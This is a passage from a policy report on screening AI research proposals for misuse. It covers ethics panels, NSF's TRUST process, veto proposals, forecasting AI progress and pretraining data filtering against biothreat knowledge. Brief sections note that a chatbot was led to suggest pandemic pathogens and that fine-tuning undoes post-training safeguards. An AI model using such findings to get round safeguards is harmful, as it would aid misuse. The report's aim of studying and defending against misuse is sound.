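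The figure for misuse is higher than the first-year counts would suggest, but the two are hard to compare because the instructions from the second year on included a list of common problems, which would have prompted more applicants to mention them. A funder also can't pick out the few most worrying projects just by knowing that a risk turns up in three out of five. Reviewers still have to judge how serious the risk is, which the panel tries to do with its private score.

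In one case the letter describes, a team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the instructions, the researchers realised that somebody could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor who used it. The panel thought this too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR voluntarily. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

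This case is probably the best argument for project review in the Stanford record. No list had flagged the algorithm, its purpose was protective, and the applicants found the danger themselves because a form required them to look for it. The case also shows how much the method depends on goodwill, since the researchers went back for more advice voluntarily. A less conscientious team might have stopped at the promise to publicise proper uses.

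When no reasonable remedy is enough, the ESR tells the team why it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, and informs the funder. The letter does not include a count of such cases.

### Judging the project instead of the field

Stanford's panel reads every proposal that HAI wants to fund. NSF handles far too many proposals for that. Congress had asked it for a list of research areas that might affect national security, and NSF sought advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) recommended against relying on such a list and proposed that NSF judge individual projects.

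JASON's main reason was that projects in the same sub-field can carry very different risks. Quantum sensors, for example, include highly accurate clocks and devices that measure gravity, which differ in their theory, technical approaches and military value. A list detailed enough to separate them would be too unwieldy to maintain. Broad categories also let applicants avoid controls by changing how they describe a project. Some projects can be presented as either robotics or AI, and only one of those descriptions would bring extra controls under the Department of Energy's system of critical technologies.

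JASON advised NSF to consider three things about each project. The first is how sensitive its potential applications are. An accurate clock has military uses, but it is a concern only if it is also small and uses little power. The second is technical maturity, measured by Technology Readiness Levels, a scale that starts with the exploration of basic principles at level 1. JASON thought that a technology's importance to security can usually be demonstrated only around levels 5 and 6. The third is whether the applications, if the project succeeds, would have a "direct and predictable" impact on national security.

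The answers place a project in one of three groups. Most basic research needs no extra measures. Research is "sensitive" if it could feasibly develop to the point of having a significant, direct and predictable impact, and NSF might then narrow the project's scope, train the researchers, ask for more frequent reports or require better computer security. Research is "highly sensitive" if someone can already show that releasing information about it would have that impact. JASON expected very few NSF projects to reach this last group, and considered formal controls, such as approval before publication or limits on who may take part, appropriate only there. These controls end a project's status as fundamental research under the Reagan-era rules, so even an informal conversation with a foreign student could break export law.

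The emphasis on maturity comes from the history of technology. Physicists once hoped to build invisibility cloaks, which would have had obvious military uses. Large cloaks proved unworkable, but the methods developed for them helped engineers make better antennas for 5G phones. Keeping the research secret from the start might have delayed the antennas without any security benefit.

This argument is weaker for AI. JASON assumes that turning an early laboratory result into working technology takes a large investment, which acts as a natural barrier. Manufacturers do face that barrier with a new kind of sensor, but when a team publishes a better way to train models together with its code, other people can try it the same afternoon. A project might therefore count as immature when NSF approves it and have its results in wide use before the grant runs out.

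JASON's criteria also cover only some kinds of AI misuse. The group looked at threats to national defence, mainly from foreign countries that might appropriate American results. It advised NSF to ask whether the United States is far enough ahead in a field to bear the burden of restrictions, a question that is relevant to rival states but not to domestic fraud. The criteria would also not cover police surveillance of a country's own citizens. An AI funder could still judge each project by its applications and maturity, but would need to replace national security with a wider idea of harm.

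### NSF's attempt to "get to yes"

NSF turned much of this advice into a process called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency, or TRUST. Zhang (2024), in *Getting to ‘Yes’*, describes how it works:

1. NSF reviews proposals for scientific merit, and only those close to receiving money go forward.
2. Analysts check whether senior members of the team hold posts with listed organisations, such as Chinese military companies.
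3. The analysts look for appointments, activities or funding that the applicants failed to disclose.
4. A team of NSF subject experts, programme officers and security staff reviews these findings and considers how the research might affect national security.
5. If the team confirms a concern, it negotiates a plan with the university to reduce the risk.

JASON had wanted NSF to identify sensitive projects before scientific reviewers saw them. Checking after scientific review saves a lot of work, since most proposals have dropped out by then. But if a project's scope changes at that stage, it may be too late for the scientific reviewers to say whether the project still makes sense.

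The plan might require NSF to tell the researchers what worries it, the researchers to give up money from a suspect source, or the team to report more often so that NSF can see whether the work is changing direction. Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's chief of research security, said that the agency wanted to "focus on mitigation, rather than decline, and get to ‘yes.’" She argued that researchers whom NSF turned away might look for money elsewhere. A funder that keeps a risky project also keeps some influence over it. If the extra reports revealed a worrying change, Keiser said, NSF would not necessarily stop the work, and might ask defence officials whether the project belonged with them. Such a referral would do more to reassure people worried about military use by a foreign country than those worried about military use by their own.

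Only the fourth step examines the research itself, and Keiser admitted that this was the difficult part. A quantum computer that breaks standard encryption is obviously dangerous, but the early-stage work that NSF usually funds rarely has such a clear application.

It is unclear whether TRUST has been applied to AI proposals. NSF announced a pilot on quantum research for the 2025 financial year, with other key technologies to follow in a second phase, and Keiser said the agency might extend the process to AI, among other areas, if the pilot went well. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* says that NSF may look for foreseeable security problems in "critical and emerging technologies", but does not name AI or give any results. NSF does not seem to have published an evaluation of the pilot. An evaluation would be useful to AI funders because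 NSF intended to learn about the burden on universities, fairness and delays to awards, which are the usual complaints about any new review.

Meanwhile, NSF has become stricter about researchers' connections. Stony Brook University reports a forthcoming policy that will prohibit senior researchers on NSF projects from working with certain restricted organisations. A flat ban is easier to apply to a named institution than to an idea, which may be why NSF still negotiates mainly over the research itself.

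### Committees, checklists and plans written in advance

NSF's process needs security specialists, whom most universities and charities don't have. Brenneis would give much of the work to research ethics committees. He compares them to the committees that review medical research, but wants procedures tailored to AI. The tailoring matters because committees designed to protect patients and volunteers had no instructions to consider anyone else, which left the gap that Stanford tried to fill. Brenneis also expects scientists to share the responsibility by governing themselves.

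Brenneis also recommends checklists. They take little effort, and the toxicity case suggests that a good prompt can make honest researchers notice a danger. But Bernstein and colleagues point out that voluntary checklists reach only the people who choose to use them, and that some conferences require ethics statements only after the research is finished. A funder can solve both problems by requiring applicants to complete the checklist.

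The European Union reviewed the ethics of research proposals on a large scale in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the procedure for two of its grant schemes. Every applicant filled in an ethics checklist. At least two independent experts usually checked the ethics of proposals being considered for funding, and serious cases went on to a fuller assessment. In one scheme, staff first set aside proposals that raised no immediate issue. The procedure covered research ethics generally, so it doesn't show how well a checklist detects misuse, but it suggests that a funder can require a form from every applicant and have experts review only a few proposals closely.

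Brenneis's other suggestion, pre-registration, could deal with the problem that plans change after they are reviewed. Before training a model, a team might record which abilities it expected, how it would test for others, and what result would lead it to pause or to keep the model private. A reviewer could later compare this record with what happened. Stanford's organisers similarly planned to ask funded teams for a yearly update on the commitments in their statements. A few projects would have to keep the record confidential, since a careful description of expected dangers could also help someone cause them.

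### Whether review needs the power to refuse

Critics doubt that a review that approves everyone can change much. Applicants may learn which phrases satisfy the panel, and the funder can point to the completed form if something goes wrong. After several rounds of correspondence, one Stanford researcher described the last round as a bit like "busy work" because the questions were not going to change the design.

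Giving reviewers the power to reject projects doesn't automatically stop review from becoming a formality. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) complain that ordinary research ethics has become for some people a "tick box" exercise, a hurdle to clear before starting, even though the committees they have in mind can withhold approval. They propose reviewing projects afterwards as well as before.

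Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They want universities and funders to create vetoes that take effect at predefined thresholds, such as credible military use or surveillance of marginalised groups. People from the affected communities would share the decision, and there would be a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. The paper argues that ethics review without authority can become a form of laundering, in which institutions treat deliberation as proof that they have behaved responsibly.

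The paper offers a small mathematical model in support. Suppose that *n* organisations share responsibility for a technology, and that each additional one cooperates with probability *α*. The enforceable share of responsibility is then *α*^(*n*−1)/*n*. With the paper's default values of six organisations and *α* = 0.95, this is about 13 per cent. In the model, competition also reduces voluntary restraint to 15 per cent of its maximum. Multiplying these two figures gives about 2 per cent, the fraction of harm that a complete set of ethics documents would prevent. With a veto, the model sets the enforceable share to 100 per cent and restraint to whatever level the veto imposes, so a full veto prevents all the harm.

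The arithmetic is correct but proves very little, because the model assumes that the veto works. In practice a veto committee might miss the danger, give in to pressure from the university or block the wrong project. Sahoo and colleagues recognise that hostile groups could capture such a committee, and call for studies of real veto decisions. The useful part of the model is its account of what happens without a veto, when each of the six organisations can say that the problem belongs to one of the others.

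Their proposal is also unclear about how far it applies before research begins. They say the veto should cover transfer and deployment, "not inquiry or publication". But they also want institutions to review military grants before accepting them, and communities to be able to block projects when funding decisions concern military uses. That would amount to a veto at the selection stage for at least some research.

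Bernstein and colleagues asked their own researchers whether the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and nobody in the survey disagreed more than mildly. Eleven of the 16 interviewees agreed to some extent, though five of them strongly preferred that the panel discuss a project repeatedly first. Several of the doubters were engineers, who feared that worries about remote harms would stop people from studying important questions. A medical researcher asked how much authority a panel should have if it suffers no consequences when a project it approved turns out badly. The organisers answer concerns about academic freedom by saying that a rejected team can look for money elsewhere, which is fair while only a few funders run such reviews but would become less so if most of them did.

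Stanford's panel has more power than its critics suggest, because a team that ignores it may wait a long time for its grant. But delay matters less to a team with other funding, and at least one panellist wanted to veto several projects that went ahead. If the panel could refuse projects as a last resort, with written reasons and an appeal, it would probably have more influence in the ordinary cases where it only wants a better plan. The power to refuse would also give applicants a reason to be less candid about risks, so a funder should keep it for projects whose dangers no change of design can reduce. Publishing the number of refusals and substantial changes each year would let outsiders see whether the review was having any effect.

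### What would happen to the five proposals

Under this view all five sample proposals would probably go ahead, most of them with changes. Changes would help most with the system that recognises people across cameras, because the engineers could build it to search only for people reported missing and to discard everyone else's data, although a later owner might remove those limits. The biology institute could leave out the most sensitive virus data and control access to the genome model. The security company could restrict its agent to finding and reporting flaws, and arrange in advance who would receive the reports. For the cheaper training method, the panel could do little more than ask for a delay before publication or a warning to those who might need to prepare, because the method's benefit and its danger both come from letting more people train models. The project to automate AI research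 would need a plan written in advance, with tests and stopping points, but the laboratory may be funding it itself, and then no outside panel could withhold money until the answers were good enough.

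## Can misuse be foreseen when a project is proposed?

Even a panel that hopes to approve every project has to decide what to worry about, which means guessing where the work will lead. People usually treat this as a single guess, but it combines three forecasts. The project has to succeed, its results have to give someone a harmful ability, and somebody has to use that ability to do harm. In principle a reviewer could multiply the probabilities:

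P(misuse) = P(success) × P(harmful ability | success) × P(misuse | harmful ability)

The vertical bar means "given". If the reviewer puts these at 40, 20 and 10 per cent, the chance of misuse is 0.8 per cent. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 6.4 per cent, a wide range for someone trying to rank forty proposals. The formula also ignores how bad the misuse would be and leaves out failed projects that produce a dangerous dataset. It is still a useful reminder that a reviewer can know a lot about one of these forecasts and almost nothing about another.

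### Whether the project will work

Researchers have tested forecasts of success more directly than forecasts of misuse, and experts have done poorly. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safeguards. They removed the results and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's reported tests. They then trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. On 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's June 2024 knowledge cutoff, it chose correctly 77 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the extra training did about as well as chance.

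Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to judge 45 pairs from topics they knew. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time. The trained system scored 64.4 per cent on the same pairs. Picking the best expert on each topic after the results were in raised the human score only to 60 per cent.

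The numbers are small, and the gap between the system and the experts is only seven pairs out of 45. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. It got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The experts agreed with their own majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per cent expected from five people guessing at random. Still, nothing in the study suggests that a panel of specialists can read two AI proposals and reliably say which will work better.

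Later studies have made machine forecasts less computationally demanding and more detailed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public tables of results and trained a small model to compare them. It reached 77.1 per cent accuracy, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without such training. However, their main test data came from the same years as the training data, so the test is closer to filling gaps in a known literature than to predicting the future.

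Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked language models to predict how much a particular change will help, which is closer to what a laboratory needs. They used records of 2,653 experiments in nine research settings. In five of those settings, they compared the predicted ranking of new experiments with the real one, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A language model averaged 0.51 from general knowledge alone and 0.77 when it was also given past records from the same setting. In one setting they tried 13 models, and the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

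That last result matters for screening because a funder usually lacks the records. An outside reviewer sees only a page or two about the applicants' pilot experiments. A reviewer who wants a better forecast should probably ask for the team's raw records of what it has tried, including failures, before looking for a more skilled expert.

An experiment's result also depends on its context. Wang and colleagues describe a change to the training procedure that had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method that looked for similar past experiments predicted an improvement. The change instead made the model worse, because the standard recipe in the new setting already used a version of the same technique.

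All these studies compare ideas on a fixed test within weeks or months of work. None shows that anyone can predict whether a three-year programme will succeed. This may not matter much for a misuse screen, since a reviewer can assume that the project will work. The applicants already argue that it will, and a failed project will seldom give a criminal anything useful. This assumption removes one factor from the formula, but it means reviewers will spend some attention on projects that come to nothing.

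### How fast the rest of the field will move

A reviewer also has to predict the state of the field when the results arrive, and experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI will progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI specialists and practised forecasters about the hard problems in a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the article that the hard set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, two more than earlier models had solved between them. The experts were wrong by years, but the test has too few problems to measure progress precisely.

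A stronger example comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. It asked for the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert answer of 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists older misses of the same kind. In mid-2022, for example, specialists expected that AI would need years to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT appeared a few months later.

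Choosing different forecasters may not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions made in 2022 on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and found that subject experts and people with proven forecasting records were about equally accurate overall.

An error that is always in the same direction is easier to correct than a random one. A funder could ask reviewers to judge each project against the field as they expect it to look in four years, even though the grant lasts two. This crude correction would overshoot if progress slowed. But the usual practice of judging proposals against today's tools is also biased, and its bias is more dangerous in a screen because it makes abilities seem further away than they are.

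### What ability will result

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation. They proposed the Transformer, a neural network design in which every word in a sentence can draw directly on every other word. They tested it on translating English into German and French, where it beat the best earlier systems, and on analysing the grammar of English sentences. The design later became the basis of ChatGPT and most other large language models, and of many systems that handle images, computer code and proteins.

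A purpose screen would have cleared the proposal because its purpose was translation, and no list of dangerous results would have included anything close to it. The largest model took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train, less than 1/400,000 of the EU's current compute threshold. A reviewer estimating the gain in ability would have seen an improvement of a couple of points on a standard translation score.

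The outcome was partly foreseeable. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they planned to try the Transformer on images, audio and video, so they expected it to be a general method. But nobody could have told from the plan how successful it would be. Many other designs from those years were also presented as general and are now forgotten, and a reviewer cautious enough to flag the Transformer would have had to flag them too.

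Forecasting is easier when a project makes an existing kind of model bigger. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and its average error, called the loss, tends to fall in a regular way as developers add computing power. A common approximation is L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the amount of compute, and developers estimate a and b from smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein of CSET and Girish Sastry of OpenAI point out that such "scaling laws" generally apply to basic measures like the loss. They mention early work on some narrower tasks, including translation, but doubt that anyone will find strict laws for malicious use.

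The loss is predictable largely because it is an average over an enormous number of words, so good and bad luck cancel out. A particular ability doesn't benefit from this averaging. Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore turn a model that rarely succeeds into one that usually does. A developer who knows next year's loss to two decimal places still doesn't know how reliable the model will be at any of those steps, because the same fall in loss could come from better grammar, better chemistry or better code.

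Even the overall trends rest on little data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) reviewed public data on 62 selected AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and METR's measure of how long a task the system can complete half the time. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the collection, 52 came from METR alone. Costa also compared seven systems that METR had tested on two versions of its task set. A doubling of this task length on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so joining the two into a single curve would distort the trend. This is one person's audit of a sample he chose, and it doesn't show that the trends are wrong, but a funder should be wary of any proposal, or any objection to one, that names the year in which an ability will arrive.

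Even a finished model can have abilities that its makers haven't found, and a better dataset won't remove this difficulty. Goldstein and Sastry call it the capability elicitation problem, and mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. Connecting the model to specialised software, or letting it retry after a failure, can bring out more abilities. Some, including cyber skills, also emerge from general training that wasn't aimed at producing them. Foreseeing a model's abilities is harder still for a reviewer who has only a plan and no model to test.

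### Who will misuse it

Governments have sometimes foreseen that a technology would be misused but been wrong about who would misuse it. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, American analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. Any safeguards the analysts designed against Soviet codebreakers would have done little to stop them.

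The largest body of evidence on where AI research ends up comes from computer vision. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of a study published in *Nature* in 2025, covers papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and the patents that cite them. A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one term from a list of surveillance words. Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that were cited by any patent, half were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79 per cent of 2,327 papers.

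The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose from roughly 330 to 1,840, the fivefold increase that headlines reported. Most of the rise came from growth in the number of papers cited by any patent, which increased three and a half times, while the share of those linked to surveillance increased by a factor of about 1.6. The percentages leave out papers that no patent has cited, so they don't mean that 79 per cent of computer-vision research contributes to surveillance.

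The counting method probably also inflates the share, because a paper counts if even one of the patents citing it is for surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues found more than 11,000 surveillance patents among some 23,000, or nearly half. If these were scattered at random, a paper cited by two patents would have a 73 per cent chance of being counted, a paper cited by three would have an 86 per cent chance, and a paper cited by many would almost certainly be counted. A surveillance patent is also not the same as misuse. Many patents never become products, and a camera that warns when a child falls into a swimming pool might well count as surveillance.

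A close reading of a smaller sample avoids some of these problems. Six people read 100 papers and 100 patents from the later years, and judged that 68 per cent of them extracted data about human bodies or body parts, such as faces. Only 1 per cent dealt solely with things other than people. The patents were similar to the papers, since Scimex reports that 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans. This evidence comes from what the researchers and inventors themselves wrote or showed, so it doesn't depend on assuming that someone else later misused their work. But CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* warns that publication counts leave out classified research and whatever companies keep to themselves.

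The use of a research direction is predictable in a weak sense, even if the use of a single paper isn't. It took no special insight to predict correctly in 2010 that computer vision would go on supplying surveillance patents. But that prediction holds almost everywhere in the field. Kalluri and colleagues looked at subfields with at least ten papers that patents had cited, and in 69 per cent of them most of those papers had led to surveillance patents. The same was true of 74 per cent of institutions and 83 per cent of countries. A funder can use figures like these to decide how much care computer vision deserves as a whole, but they give little help in choosing which four of forty vision proposals to read closely.

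The wording of a proposal may not help reviewers foresee misuse either. Kalluri and colleagues found that papers often call people "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "people". Titles from the 1990s often used harmless-sounding words such as "edge" and "surfaces", yet half of the papers from that decade with patents ended up in surveillance. A reviewer would learn more by asking which datasets the team will use and what the pictures show.

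Applicants could in theory do much of this thinking themselves. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required a statement on the wider effects of each paper. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of these statements, which covered subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. They found that the statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Do and colleagues (2023), in *"That's important, but..."*, interviewed 20 computer scientists about how they anticipate unintended consequences. Most considered it important, but few did it regularly. They had no established procedure for it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly.

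Neither study checked whether anyone's predictions came true, so they measure effort more than foresight. If researchers foresee little partly because they aren't given time or a method, a funder who asks at the right moment may get better answers than the published record suggests. Stanford's panel got such answers from the team that predicted toxic chemicals, but asking won't help with a use that nobody has imagined.

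### The evidence available before work starts

Goldstein and Sastry divide the evidence on misuse into three stages. Plausibility concerns whether a system can do a harmful task, performance concerns how well it does it, and observed use concerns whether people actually use it that way. They wrote with finished general-purpose systems in mind, and all three stages need a system to study. When a project is proposed, that system doesn't exist yet, so a reviewer's evidence must come from similar systems.

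| Stage | Usual evidence | Nearest substitute before a project starts |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Testers who try to make the system do harm | The same tests on an earlier model or a pilot version |
| Performance | Standard tests, experiments with users, estimates of cost | How well criminals could already do the job with existing tools |
| Observed use | Company monitoring, journalism, records of incidents | Known misuse of similar systems |

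The substitutes are better than nothing, and the one for plausibility may be quite good when a project extends an existing model. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin. Testers should treat a danger as plausible if a system can't yet do something harmful but is close enough that further training might enable it. A funder could apply the same rule when a project is proposed, and flag it if the model it builds on is already that close. But if a team starts from a new idea, as Vaswani and colleagues did, the funder has no existing model to test.

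Reviewers seem most often to forget to compare a project with existing tools, though they can do this without any model. In 2023 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, along with information on making them, and the result alarmed politicians. The exercise hadn't tested whether the students could have found as much with a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry report that later studies that did make such a comparison had less clear-cut results. A reviewer can likewise ask what somebody with bad intentions could already do without the proposed project. If they could already do nearly everything it would enable, the project adds little danger even if it succeeds completely.

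Observed use is the most direct evidence of misuse, but it takes the longest to arrive. It is also incomplete, because competent criminals avoid detection and those who are caught may not be typical. Goldstein and Sastry add that expert judgement is a poor substitute. They cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of those papers, fewer than half the forecasts came true.

Before any of the three stages, someone has to name the misuse to look for. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking specialists in different fields, reviewing past incidents and checking published lists of risks. This is the only step a reviewer can complete before a project begins, and every later test depends on it, because people don't test for dangers they haven't thought of.

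### Watching for events instead of dates

If forecasts are this poor, a funder can decide in advance what would count as a sign of danger instead of trying to predict when the danger will arrive. The National Academies recommended this for biology in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Their second recommendation, reproduced in full in *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), is that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute develop an "if-then" strategy. Officials would keep checking which biological data exist and what AI models can do with them, and would use each new development to decide what to look at next.

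The Academies give four examples. If scientists establish clear links between the genetic sequences of viruses and the severity of the disease they cause, officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity. If good data linking viral family trees to outbreak records appear, they should look for new models of how viruses spread. If a model can work out from sequences how a pathogen causes disease or spreads, officials should watch for attempts to make existing pathogens worse. And if a model could reliably generate a new virus able to reproduce, they should assess the risk of a biological weapon.

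The examples begin with data because a biological model needs large amounts of it. Collecting the data takes time and is often visible to others. A dataset therefore gives earlier warning than a finished model, and assessing it takes less forecasting than assessing a model that nobody has trained. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* supports the strategy mainly because it leaves useful research alone until there is a concrete reason for concern.

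A funder can write the same kind of rule into a grant. The biology institute with the genome model might agree that if it obtains data on how severely each virus variant affects patients, it will tell the funder and test the model before training it further. The engineers working on recognition across cameras might agree to another review if a police force asks to use the system. Neither condition requires anyone to predict whether these events will happen. But the rule has to name who will check for the event and what action follows, or the team will notice the event and carry on.

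The Academies' own examples are weaker on this point, since their actions are to evaluate, assess and watch. An official who followed all four could end up with thorough records but no means of stopping anything. Some of the conditions are also vague. Scientists may argue for years about whether the links between sequences and severity have become "clear". Like the Biosecurity Data Levels, a rule triggered by new data does nothing about data that are already public.

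*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that Congress appoint a coordinator within the US government to collect reports of dangerous abilities from developers and outside researchers. The coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies that can prepare a defence. A university funder could require its grant holders to report in the same way. The scheme starts once somebody has found an ability, while the Academies' data conditions apply earlier, so using both would work better than using either alone.

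If-then rules still require foresight, because somebody must know which event to wait for. Biologists can name some of these events because they have spent decades studying how viruses spread and cause disease. Naming one is much harder for a cheaper way of training language models, because no single dataset or customer marks the point at which the method becomes dangerous. In 2017 nobody would have thought to attach a condition about fraud or computer intrusion to a project on translation.

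A broader condition might have worked better. The funder could have asked for a new review if researchers outside translation began getting better results with the Transformer than with their own methods. That condition would have been met in 2018, when several groups used the Transformer to build general language models. By then the method had been public for a year and anyone could copy it, so Collingridge's dilemma would have applied again. The review could have led people to prepare for the consequences, but it could not have stopped the method from spreading.

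## Can dangerous abilities be separated from general ones?

A reviewer who foresees a danger still has to decide what to do about it, which depends on what else the team would lose by avoiding it. If the team can leave out the dangerous ability and keep everything it wanted, a funder can ask it to do so even when the danger is doubtful. But when the danger and the benefits come from the same improvement, the team can prevent the danger only by giving up the improvement. Separability is the degree to which developers can leave out a dangerous ability while keeping useful general ones.

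Much of the dispute over screening depends on whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general ones. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example they can't be separated at all, since a model that couldn't write a phisher's email couldn't write anyone else's. People who favour a capability screen expect most dangerous abilities to be like that. Those who favour a list of dangerous results are usually thinking of viruses, and those who want to adjust each project assume that most plans contain something the team can do without. They may all be right about their own examples, so it makes sense to look at the evidence one field at a time.

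### Leaving hazardous text out of a language model

The most careful experiment on this question suggests that dangerous abilities can be separated from general ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on a hazardous subject before training would keep a language model ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on the full text collection, and the others on filtered versions of it.

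The filter began with a list of technical terms that another language model drew up from about 24,500 documents related to biological threats. The strict version discarded any document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. A gentler version sent documents flagged in the final stage to a second program, trained on examples labelled by experts, and discarded only those that the program also classified as hazardous. This lowered the share removed from that stage to 5 per cent, so nearly half of what the strict filter discarded there was acceptable by the second program's classification.

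O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions cover knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so a model can score well above chance without any knowledge of biology. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also built a harder test that never presents the options together.

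The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, although a method that suppresses knowledge after training worked slightly better on those questions. The team found no apparent loss in other areas, including law, history, everyday physical reasoning and the ability to follow a long passage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

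For a funder, the most useful result is that filtering dangerous material out of the training data withstands further training better than suppressing the knowledge once a model exists. Developers often try suppression, but earlier safeguards of this kind usually failed after a few hundred steps of further training. In the team's own comparison, even training on unrelated text undid them. Models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of training on text about the missing subject. Developers can only filter data before training, so reviewers can ask for a stronger safeguard when selecting projects than after a model is finished.

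### How far the filtering result goes

The models in this experiment were weak, so there was not much hazardous knowledge to keep out. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, only slightly better than it would have scored by always picking the longest answer. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from neighbouring parts of science, and the team suggests testing how the effect changes with larger models. The questions also test factual knowledge, but a real attempt to make a weapon would require other abilities too.

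A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. The added risk is limited, because a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. Companies that run models on their own servers could keep the general model filtered and connect it to a specialised database only for customers they trust. But someone with a copy of the model file could combine documents with further training, and none of the defences the team tested withstood that combination.

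Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of behaviour and not others. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents has no other way to learn them. A tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. This is a hypothesis, but reviewers could sensibly start by asking whether the danger consists of facts that only a few sources contain.

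A failed experiment in the same study suggests that it is hard to draw a clear line around a subject, even when the facts are precise. The team tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false statements about biological threats, but this often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false statements familiarised the models with the subject, which helped them guess.

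### A genome model without human viruses

Biologists have tried a similar exclusion on a much larger model. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model that learns from DNA instead of words. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, from organisms of every kind. The team left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants) out of the training data. It planned to publish the model file, code and data, so it could not count on controlling how they were used afterwards.

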